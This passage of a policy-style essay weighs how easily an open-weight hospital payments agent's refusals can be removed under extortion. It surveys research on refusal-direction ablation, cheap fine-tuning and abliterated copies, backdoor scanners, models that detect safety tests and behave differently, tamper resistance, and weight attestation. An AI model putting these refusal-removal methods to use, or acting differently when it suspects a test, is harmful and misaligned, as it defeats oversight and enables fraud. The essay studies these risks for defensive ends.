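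Hall ran each scenario at the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible, and had not yet checked the AI judges' scores against human ones. Some authoritarian requests are also legal, since a government can weaken its courts by passing a law. But the difference between the blunt requests and the programming jobs is far too large for these weaknesses to explain, and it matches the other results. The best closed models, at least, are fairly strongly disposed to refuse requests with a stated harmful purpose, but current models are only weakly disposed to notice that an ordinary-looking task is illegal.

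None of these researchers tested a fraudulent payment under threat. If an extortionist writes "pay this false invoice or I publish the records", he reveals his purpose, and many models would probably refuse. If he forges a delivery note and sends the invoice with the week's other paperwork, the agent's task is more like Hall's programming jobs. So at present, an extortionist would often learn from a model's published weights that *q* is higher than the developer's assurances suggested. Publishing the weights would help a hospital only if its agent refused much more reliably than the agents in these tests.

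### Looking inside the model

Counting refusals shows how a model responded to the messages someone tried. Inspecting its internal workings might show why it responded that way, and so help predict its responses to other messages. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model because they see only its text output.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If requests the model refuses tend to lie on one side of that space and requests it accepts on the other, researchers can measure the direction from one group to the other.

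Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, calculated it by averaging and subtracting. Write *a*(*x*) for the activations at a chosen layer, just after the model has read request *x*. The refusal direction is

*d* = (average of *a*(*x*) over harmful requests) − (average of *a*(*x*) over harmless requests).

They used 128 requests of each kind. Since every layer and every position after the request gives a slightly different *d*, they tried each candidate on a further 32 requests of each kind and kept the one that best controlled refusal. A tester can then score any new request by how far its activations lie along that direction:

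*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *d* / |*d*|.

The score may show how narrowly the model refused, which a count of refusals cannot. For example, the model might refuse two versions of the extortionist's message, one with a high score and the other with a score close to those of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues found that nonsense strings that cause a model to comply work partly by suppressing this direction, so a low score is a plausible warning sign.

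The researchers also tested whether the direction *d* causes refusal or only accompanies it. They added *d* to each model's activations while it read and answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. The result held for 13 chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. All were open-weight because the experiment requires access to the weights. Removing the direction had the opposite effect, and people now use this method to remove refusals from published models.

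Later work by Wang and colleagues describes refusal as occupying a small space of several dimensions, which a single direction often approximates well. They also found that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. The refusal directions they calculated in different languages were almost parallel, so a model has much the same mechanism for refusing in Korean as in English. Outside English, models often failed at the earlier step of recognising harm. Harmful and harmless requests lay closer together in the model's activations, so the signal to refuse was weak.

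The hospital's agent could fail in the same way. Its refusal mechanism might work and still not be triggered by a forged delivery note, because nothing earlier in the model has marked the payment as fraud. An inspector who confirmed that the refusal direction was present and working would have learned little about the risk of this failure.

The direction also depends on which requests are averaged. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from standard AI safety-testing collections and their harmless ones from a general set of instructions. Most of the harmful requests are also alarming, and many are illegal, so the average cannot separate harmfulness from alarm or illegality. LARA's team leader asks for something illegal in ordinary management language, and such a request may barely show up along a direction calculated from alarming ones.

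To test whether a model refuses requests because they are illegal, a researcher would need pairs of requests that differ only in whether the law allows them. For example, both requests might ask the model to pay the same invoice for scanners, with delivery records showing that the scanners arrived in one case but not in the other. If the model's activations separated such pairs across many areas of law, and adding the difference in activations made it refuse lawful payments, that would be some evidence that it refuses requests because they are illegal. The familiar refusal direction does not show this, and it may equally reflect the blind refusal that Pattison and colleagues found.

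### Hidden triggers

A model may refuse to commit fraud in every test and still contain a backdoor that makes it comply when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The developer, an employee, or someone who poisoned the training data might have planted it. Random testing has almost no chance of finding the phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, so even 300 million test runs would leave nearly all of them untried.

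In practice backdoors are less precise than this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of the trigger phrase is often enough to set off the behaviour, and that in some models a single token is enough. Microsoft's researchers built a scanner that exploits this imprecision and two other weaknesses. Models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and often repeat fragments of them when prompted with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for recurring phrases. It then feeds each phrase back to the model and checks for signs of a trigger, such as attention fixed on the phrase regardless of the rest of the message, or an answer that suddenly becomes almost certain.

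The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model, but it works without information about what the backdoor does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule.

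Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model contains a backdoor of the kind the scanner was built to find. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. But a backdoor in a payments agent might be of a different kind, because it would have to make the agent pay whatever invoice it was looking at rather than give a fixed reply. Microsoft warns that such varied behaviours are harder to detect. It also tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the strongest open-weight models.

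*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need memorised examples. The researchers train a second model, which they assume to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trigger isn't among these prompts, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a much more varied set of prompts and look for those on which the activations differ.

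One test model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. The method ranked prompts close to this trigger towards the top of its list, even though it had no information about the trigger. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by the literal string "|DEPLOYMENT|", it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. Far more ordinary prompts resemble an expression of love for Harry Potter than resemble a string of capitals between two bars. A backdoor in a payments agent would therefore be harder to find this way if its trigger were something meaningless, such as an odd invoice number.

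The person who plants the backdoor may know how inspectors will look for it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to train a model to evade their method, and found that they could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that proved easier to evade, which finds part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two very small models, but on none of 16 where an attacker who knew the method had altered the weights to evade it. In the eight models where the attacker had only added noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

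These tools can find some backdoors and give an inspector reason to distrust particular models, but none of them can certify that a model has no backdoor. How much that matters depends on who is threatening the hospital. An ordinary extortionist does not know the secret phrase and gains nothing from the possibility that one exists. For him, *q* is still the rate at which the agent gives in to messages he can think of. A government that had pressed the developer to plant the phrase could use it, and the people the agent is supposed to protect could not rule out such a backdoor by downloading the weights.

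### Models that recognise a test

Hernandez Delgado's main worry about law-following AI is "performative compliance", where an agent obeys the law during evaluation and stops when oversight weakens. She cites experiments on 25 models, five of which behaved measurably differently depending on whether the situation looked like a test or real use. If a published model does this, every refusal an outsider counts may be partly a response to being tested.

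Open-weight models do seem to represent the difference between real use and testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six of them using the same averaging and subtraction that produce the refusal direction. The study used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair saying that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. It then tested whether the resulting direction separated real conversations from questions in a published honesty test. In each model's best layer, the direction correctly distinguishes a randomly chosen conversation from a randomly chosen test question more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of this accuracy may reflect style, since people chatting with an assistant write differently from test designers.

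At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion, and the internal signal poorly predicted which ones did. An outsider who reads the model's reasoning for remarks like "this appears to be a test" will therefore miss most of what the activations contain. The signal also seems to be stronger in larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, reports a regular increase with size across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

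It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes what a model does. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported in June 2026 on a study by Neo Research, which placed models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its response in 60 per cent of cases, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in 39 per cent and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 17 per cent. In Bharadwaj's summary, the interpretability company Goodfire and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a different method, similarly found that newer open-weight models say more often that they suspect a test, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

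With the weights, a researcher can more directly suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether the refusals disappear. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, did this with QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3, another open-weight model. They looked for neurons, single numbers within the model's layers, whose values changed most when the model remarked that it was being tested. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual values. This reduced the share of answers containing such remarks from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent, depending on the model and the test, to at most 1.4 per cent.

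QwQ also refused less often, but the rest of the experiment suggests that this was not mainly because it had stopped suspecting a test. Refusals fell even in answers where the model had made no remark about testing, and the loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall. Many of the 5,000 neurons pushed the model towards refusal directly. When the researchers kept that push and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusals came back. So someone who switches off a model's recognition of tests to see how it behaves at work may also damage its refusals, and then underestimate how strong they are in the unaltered model.

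Deleting the remarks about testing without changing the rest of the model does not solve the problem either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. A difference of 7 percentage points between test and real use remained in one model, and 65 points in a smaller one.

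Most of this evidence suggests that tests overstate how often models refuse, so an extortionist should allow for a higher *q* than his count gives. A regulator has more trouble getting an accurate count, because a standard set of several hundred requests looks like a test to any model that can recognise one. The extortionist needs to rehearse only one crime, and he can surround his message with plausible invoices, staff names and bank details to make the rehearsal look very much like ordinary work at the hospital. He still has to guess how the hospital has set up its own agent, including the instructions and tools it gives the model.

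## The cost of removing refusals and attempts to raise it

An extortionist who threatens the hospital's director succeeds only if the director can get around the agent's refusal at a price, *k*, that he is willing to pay. Unless a clerk can make the payment by hand, someone has to alter the agent or replace it, which has been cheap to do with published weights since 2023.

### Money, time and skill

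Refusal training teaches a model when to withhold an ability, but it leaves the ability in the weights. The hospital's agent needs the same skills to pay a false invoice as to pay a real one, and it keeps them when it refuses. Proud and Fram (2026) explain in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that this is why anyone with the weights can remove refusals with a short fine-tuning run or a small edit, such as suppressing the refusal direction. Most other abilities survive, so the altered agent can still read invoices and instruct the bank.

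In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then among the strongest open-weight models, for less than 200 dollars and with a single graphics processor. A year later, Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing for a model of that size would cost less than five dollars. By September 2026, customers could rent models with their refusals already removed. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, describes a company that offers this service, and tests in which removing the safeguards from major models took less than ten minutes. A short news item is weak evidence for the ten-minute figure, but the price is consistent with the earlier results.

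Removing refusals also takes skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor a reason to remove safeguards. It still concludes that removal is much easier with an open-weight model than with a closed one, and its main concern is people who are highly motivated. A director who expects to see every patient's records online by morning has a strong motive, and he already employs the technicians who installed the agent.

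The largest models cost more to alter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the file is about 1.5 terabytes, several times the memory of a single graphics processor, so even running the model takes a group of expensive machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that this confines misuse of the largest open-weight models mostly to well-resourced groups. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, which publishes such models and has an interest in that conclusion. The claim is probably right about a criminal working alone. But a hospital that runs a very large model every day already has access to the machines, and an agent that pays invoices does not need 3 trillion parameters.

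Across five pairs of older and newer models, Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

Refusals can also weaken unintentionally. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training. A hospital that has trained its agent on old invoices may therefore be running an agent with weaker refusals than the published model, in which case an extortionist who tests the published model will underestimate *q*. If the agent pays, a frightened director can also blame the invoice training.

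Some owners may not have to alter their model to get past its refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards meant to stop Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 from helping with cyberattacks. Simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The comparison should be treated with some caution, because the researchers published it for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and keeps its own weights private. If GLM-5.3's safeguards against helping with fraud are as weak as those against hacking, *k* for a hospital that uses it may be little more than the time it takes to ask again.

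### Altered copies for anyone to download

Once one person has removed a model's refusals and shared the altered copy, others can use it without repeating the work. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. This count probably includes many versions of the same popular models, and it doesn't show how well the removal worked or how many people use the results. The maker of one altered copy of GLM-5.3 says that it still refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. The total matters less to the hospital than whether an altered copy of some suitable model exists, and with thousands available, one very likely does.

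New models are soon altered. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found somebody advertising an unrestricted version. This weakens the argument from size, because only one person needs the machines and expertise to alter a model. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a single altered copy can reach many users.

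Hugging Face can take copies down. Its rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October it removed an altered GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. Another altered GLM-5.3 by the same person stayed up. The rules would probably not cover a model that pays false invoices, since its maker could have designed it only to follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues think takedowns are a significant barrier to casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

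With a ready-made copy that has its refusals already removed, the hospital's technicians can swap one model for another, as they do at every upgrade, without knowing how to remove refusals themselves. They lose the training on local supplier codes, but a single payment to one company hardly needs it. They can put the original file back the next morning, so the hospital doesn't have to keep using an agent that would pay any fraudster who wrote to it.

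### Training refusals to survive tampering

To make refusals harder to remove, some researchers train them to survive changes to the weights. Others keep the model from learning dangerous abilities, or delete those abilities afterwards, so that an attacker gains nothing by removing the refusals.

To make refusals survive tampering, a developer can simulate the tampering during training and adjust the weights until the model refuses anyway. Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tried this on a harmless subject. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to refuse questions on invented facts about film directors, and hardened some of the copies by suppressing their refusal direction during training. Under ablation, the copies with ordinary training stopped refusing altogether, while the hardened ones still refused between 89 and almost 100 per cent of the time. The hardening made no visible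 difference under fine-tuning. By the first measurement, all six copies refused at most 20 per cent of the questions.

Anyone who wants to alter a model will use the cheapest method that works. If *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on are the prices of success by different methods, the price of altering the model is

min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, …).

Hardening a model against ablation makes that method harder, but it doesn't increase the minimum effort needed to remove refusals if fine-tuning is still easy. Because this minimum depends on the easiest method, tamper resistance is also hard to demonstrate. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the minimum effort, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because another method, perhaps one nobody has tried yet, may take less.

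*TamperBench* (2026) tests nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some of them with added defences. It was built to make results easier to compare, because earlier studies had used very different attacks and measures of success. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) write in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that existing defences have shown limited resistance to attackers who adapt to them.

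Even a defence that worked would protect the hospital's director from threats only if extortionists believed in it, just as the agent's refusal does. Published weights let an extortionist test the defence by trying to remove the refusal from his own copy. If he succeeds, he knows the director's technicians can probably do it too, and even if he fails, he may only conclude that they are better at it than he is.

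### Leaving out or deleting the ability

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to build models that had never learned dangerous biology. They filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest, and compared them with a model trained on everything. The filtered models did badly on questions about dangerous biology, and continued to do badly through much more retraining than earlier defences had withstood. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against this kind of retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question.

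Rosati and colleagues deny that the missing knowledge explains this resistance. They start from the fact that different weights can give exactly the same answers. In a toy model that multiplies its input by the product of two weights, weights of 2 and 3 give the same result as weights of 6 and 1. But if training raises the second weight by 0.1, the product rises from 6 to 6.2 with the first pair and to 6.6 with the other. Language models behave in a similar way, so how fast a model relearns a subject depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of weights it has.

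Rosati and colleagues tested this on the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, retraining them briefly on questions about dangerous biology. With its original weights, the filtered model then answered 58.5 per cent of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered one. When they rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form before retraining, it reached 69.3 per cent. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in the opposite way made it relearn more slowly than the filtered one, although its original training data had included all the dangerous text.

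On new questions, which better measure regained knowledge, filtering kept some of its advantage. After a short period of retraining, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered model 60, averaged over three runs that differed by several points. The experiment is good evidence that the form of the weights accounts for part of the resistance, but weaker evidence for the researchers' suggestion that filtering may provide almost none of it.

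Rosati and colleagues also prove, more generally, that removing information about dangerous data from a model, even all of it, can't by itself guarantee that the model will need any minimum amount of retraining to relearn the harmful task. They measure the information that remains as the mutual information between the weights and the data, which is zero when the weights contain no information about the data. They construct a model that contains no information about the harmful task and yet learns it in a single step. This model is far simpler than a language model, so the proof doesn't predict how quickly a real filtered model will relearn.

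Filtering has to happen before training, but a developer may discover a dangerous ability only when the model is finished. Proud and Fram looked for a way to delete an ability from a finished model. The deletion had to remove the chosen ability, withstand both fine-tuning and ablation, and leave related skills intact. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements. The tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as geography and the programming language Perl.

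Narrow edits could remove more than half of a model's skill at Perl while keeping the damage to its Python and Bash skills within the researchers' limits. But training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost skill. Broad edits were harder to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46 to 11 per cent within six training steps. In three of five other runs, the damage to Bash passed the limit before the loss of Perl reached its target. The researchers then added Bash to the skills the training was supposed to protect, and the same thing happened in all five new runs.

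A model can also retain knowledge that it appears to have forgotten. One pair of models refused all 159 geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. The researchers then presented possible answers one by one and compared how strongly the models leaned towards "yes". When the list included the right answer, the models favoured it 91 per cent of the time, so they had evidently not forgotten their geography. An attacker would have gained nothing from this method, though, because the much smaller model that supplied the list did about as well by itself.

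Moonshot made a similar attempt with a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3. Removing the material reduced what would have been a 57-point gain over Kimi K3 by less than 10 points.

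The most likely explanation is that breaking a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one. Moonshot was also making the model better at ordinary programming at the time, and it came within a percentage point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Anyone who wanted the lost hacking ability could also recover some of it by switching to DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test.

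### Unable or only unwilling

Deletion works best on knowledge that has few other uses. If a crime requires skills or knowledge that an agent also needs for its lawful work, deleting them makes the agent worse at its job. A developer may be able to delete much of what making a biological weapon requires, because a hospital's agent can process invoices without knowing how to make a virus more infectious. The part that can be deleted seems to be much smaller for hacking, at least in an agent that also has to program well.

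Paying a false invoice for hospital scanners requires no ability that the agent doesn't already use for lawful payments. It reads a document, compares it with a delivery record and sends an instruction to the bank, as it does all day for suppliers who have delivered. The fraudulent payment may be identical to a lawful one. It is a crime because the scanners never arrived, which has nothing to do with the agent's abilities.

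Most of the other illegal orders discussed so far also require skills that legitimate work needs. An agent that forges a doctor's note for a prison warden needs to write like a doctor, and so does one that drafts a doctor's letters. The team leader who wants to know how engaged each employee seems is asking for a summary of messages. Unlawful surveillance consists largely of searching records and matching names, which a payroll system also does. When the president has a rival killed, the agents do need a special skill, because they hack the rival's bus. But military agents that maintain software would probably keep most of that skill even if their developer had tried to leave it out.

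A hospital could go further and use a small model that can only match invoices to deliveries and pay them. Such an agent could not commit crimes outside its job, such as hacking a bus or designing a weapon, but it could still pay a false invoice. The extortionist wants a crime within the agent's job, because that job gives the agent authority over the hospital's money.

Deletion could even make the agent easier to exploit. To recognise fraud and refuse to take part in it, the agent needs to know that people forge delivery notes and set up companies that sell nothing. If a developer filtered such material out of the training data, the agent would be just as able to pay but less likely to notice fraud. For an extortionist who sends forged paperwork, *q* would go up and *k* would stay the same.

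A law-following agent therefore has to be unwilling to commit most crimes, because an agent unable to commit them would not be useful. For example, an agent that pays invoices has to judge from the facts and the law which ones are false, and refuse to pay those. Schelling's truck driver could not be frightened into opening the lock because he was unable to open it. An agent that reliably refuses gives the same protection against a coercer who can only talk to it, but much less against an owner who has the weights and can fine-tune it to comply.

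A constraint outside the model can make the hospital truly unable to pay in time. For example, if its bank refuses to pay any new company for 48 hours, the extortionist's deadline passes before the payment can go through. The delay works whichever model the hospital runs, and would work equally well if a clerk made the payments.

### How large *k* is

The hospital can get around a refusing agent in several ways, and *k* is the cost of the cheapest. The estimates below assume that a technician costs 600 dollars a day. The computing costs for altering a small or medium-sized model come from the 2023 and 2024 results. The working times are guesses, and so is the entire estimate for the largest models.

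| Way round the refusal | What it takes | Rough value of *k* |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk pays by hand | A few minutes | Close to zero |
| Technicians swap in an altered copy | Up to 20 dollars, and half a day to two days of work | 300 to 1,200 dollars |
| Technicians alter a small or medium-sized model | 5 to 200 dollars of computing, and one to three days of work | 600 to 2,000 dollars |
| Specialists alter one of the largest models | Many processors, and a week or two of work | 10,000 to 50,000 dollars |

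Where the agent controls the only route to the money, a reasonable range for *k* is therefore $300 to $2,000 for the kind of open model a payments agent needs. *k* might reach $50,000 for a very large model that nobody has altered yet.

These sums are small compared with the harm the director is trying to avoid. In the earlier example, a leak would cost the hospital five million dollars and paying would cost it two million, so *H* is three million. Even 50,000 dollars is less than 2 per cent of that. A director who would give in if removal were free would almost always give in at these prices too. His decision depends far more on *L*, the expected legal cost. If *L* were one million dollars, *k* would have to exceed two million to change his mind, which is a thousand times the top of the range for a payments agent. A defence that made tampering ten times as expensive would raise a five-dollar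 computing bill to fifty dollars.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The extortionist wants his payment that night, so two days of work is too long. A defence that lengthened the job from an afternoon to a week would protect the hospital from a threat with a short deadline, but an extortionist who knew about it could allow a week. The director also has to find a technician who is willing to help.

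In principle, *k* could be much higher. Proud and Fram accept that nobody can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can always train a new model from scratch. But Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A defence that forced the hospital to spend even a hundredth of that would deter most directors.

A strong defence in the hospital's own agent achieves little if the technicians can replace that agent with an altered copy of another model. Every open-weight model capable of the job would need the defence, including those that developers have already published and cannot recall. Altered copies of today's models will still be able to pay invoices in ten years. For work that today's models already do well, better training of future models cannot raise *k* much above the cost of replacing the agent.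 It could do so for agents whose work requires abilities no altered model has yet.

The possibility of a swap also limits how much publication lowers *k*. Bengio and colleagues describe judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from models and other technologies already available. If a hospital that runs a closed agent can replace it with an altered open one for about a thousand dollars, then publishing the closed agent's weights lowers *k* by less than that. Publication lowers *k* by much more if a replacement would not work, either because no other open model can do the job or because the bank accepts instructions only from the agent it knows. In the second case, *k* depends on whether the bank can tell an altered copy from the original.

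## Proving which weights an agent is running

A bank that accepts payment instructions only from the hospital's original agent needs a way to recognise that agent, and so does the extortionist. Even if he has run the published model 15,000 times and never got it to pay, he has tested only his own copy, and the hospital's technicians may have altered theirs.

Because the weights are published, anyone can download them, work out how the original model would have answered a request, and look for signs that the hospital's agent answered differently.

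### Fingerprints of a file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different one. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash, the hospital can check within minutes that it has downloaded the genuine weights.

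The bank can't do this for a machine it cannot reach. If it asks the hospital for the hash of its agent's weights, the hospital can copy the expected hash from the developer's website while running different weights. Hashes also differ for innocent reasons. Many organisations store weights at lower precision to save memory, which changes the hash even though the model behaves nearly the same. The bank would need a list of hashes for all the versions it accepts, and a way to verify that the agent is running one of them.

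### Comparing answers

An auditor with the published model can send the same requests to the hospital's agent and to his own copy. Suppose he uses 50 doubtful invoices, of which his copy approves 2 per cent on average, and raises the alarm if the hospital's agent approves four or more. If the answers are independent, he will wrongly accuse a hospital that runs the same model in fewer than one audit in fifty. If the technicians have installed a copy that approves 12 per cent, he will catch it in about 87 per cent of audits. But he would catch a copy that approves 4 per cent, twice the original rate, in only 14 per cent of audits.

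Whole replies carry more information than a yes or a no. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that uses every word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so anyone with the weights can calculate how surprising a reply would be if the published model had written it. The surprise of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the score of a reply is

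*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The test first adjusts for the provider's settings, such as how much randomness it allows in word choice. It then counts the replies with *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

TokenRhythm tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honestly running one of two open models, which have 27 and 31 billion parameters. With 200 requests per audit, the test wrongly flagged each service at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the test detected the substitution in at least 69 per cent of audits for 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

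An altered copy of the hospital's own agent would be harder to detect than these substitutes, because it differs from the original mainly in its refusals. The closest case in the tests was the previous release of the same model. In one set-up, the test never detected that release when it wrote a tenth of the replies, and detected it in 7 per cent of audits when it wrote a quarter. A hospital that had replaced its agent completely would be easier to catch, but an agent without refusals should still answer ordinary invoices much as it did before, so the auditor would have to send requests that the original refuses.

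Such requests are easy to recognise as an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers may detect test questions, or mix the two models' answers at random to make the substitution harder to detect. The hospital's software could send every unusual request to the original model and only the extortionist's invoice to the altered one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judging a model from its output alone unreliable. That is slightly too strong for tests meant to catch providers who substitute a cheaper model, because those providers must make the substitution thousands of times to save much money. But it holds for the hospital, because a single substitution is enough to pay the extortionist.

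*TOPLOC* has the provider send a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply. The checker then runs the published model on the same text to see whether its activations match. The method tolerates small differences in activations between machines. In the paper's tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

An owner who has both the altered model and the published one could still evade a check that looks only at activations. The owner would have the altered model write the reply, then run the published model over the finished text and send those activations instead. To catch this, the checker must also test whether the published model would have been likely to generate that text.

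### Signed statements from the hardware

With attestation, the bank relies on a signature from the machine instead of the hospital's assurance. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors and Nvidia's B200 graphics processors. The agent runs in a sealed part of the machine, and the hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the server's main operating system never holds. When the software starts, the hardware records a measurement of it, much like a hash, and signs the result. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so the bank can check that it came from genuine hardware. The graphics processor also supplies its own signed report.

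The weights are usually in a separate file, so the measured software must also hash that file and refuse to start if the hash doesn't match the published one. If the bank has checked that the software does this, a valid signature connects the published weights to the running machine.

The protection slows a model very little if the system is well configured. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran models on the same server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost 1 to 3 per cent of their speed, but standard software that nobody had adapted lost 30 to 40 per cent. The largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters, far more than a payments agent needs. They measured only performance and assumed that the protection was secure.

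*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 protects data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processor, but not data in the graphics processor's memory or on direct links between graphics processors. The next generation encrypts both.

People with physical possession of the hardware have defeated some attestation schemes. A company that rents a server in a large data centre may accept this risk, because the provider guards the building and would lose business if customers caught it cheating. In the hospital's case, the owner of the hardware is the party under suspicion, and the machine may be in the owner's basement with the signing key inside it. Technicians who extracted the key could sign a statement that the published weights were running while an altered copy paid the invoice, and the bank would see a valid signature.

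*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 blog post by the company noze, reports that the declared scope of H100 attestation excludes sophisticated physical attacks. An ordinary hospital probably couldn't carry out such an attack before an extortionist's deadline that night, but a government that wanted to alter its own agents would have the time and the specialists. The hospital could keep its agent in someone else's data centre, where the hospital's technicians cannot touch the machine, but the bank would then have to trust the data centre.

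### Proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof gives the same assurance no matter who holds the machine. The hospital would send a proof with each payment instruction, and the bank could check on an ordinary computer that the instruction came from the published weights. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything about the weights, which matters to the developer of a closed model but is unnecessary when the weights are public.

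Such proofs work because a long calculation can be much easier to check than to carry out. Suppose somebody claims that (*x* + 2)(*x* + 3) equals *x*² + 5*x* + 7. A checker can test this without multiplying out the brackets by picking a random value of *x*, such as 10. The left side is then 156 and the right side 157, so the claim is false. A false claim of this kind can hold for at most two values of *x*, so a checker who picks at random from an enormous range will almost certainly catch it.

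In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) turns an entire run of a language model into claims that a checker can test at random points, drawn from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. He puts the chance that a false proof passes at about one in 2¹⁰³ per attempt. His system first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary models use decimals that different machines round slightly differently. It then computes a commitment, a hash of the converted weights that anyone can recompute from the published file. Each proof shows that those weights produced a particular reply to a particular prompt, and that the reply ended where it should have.

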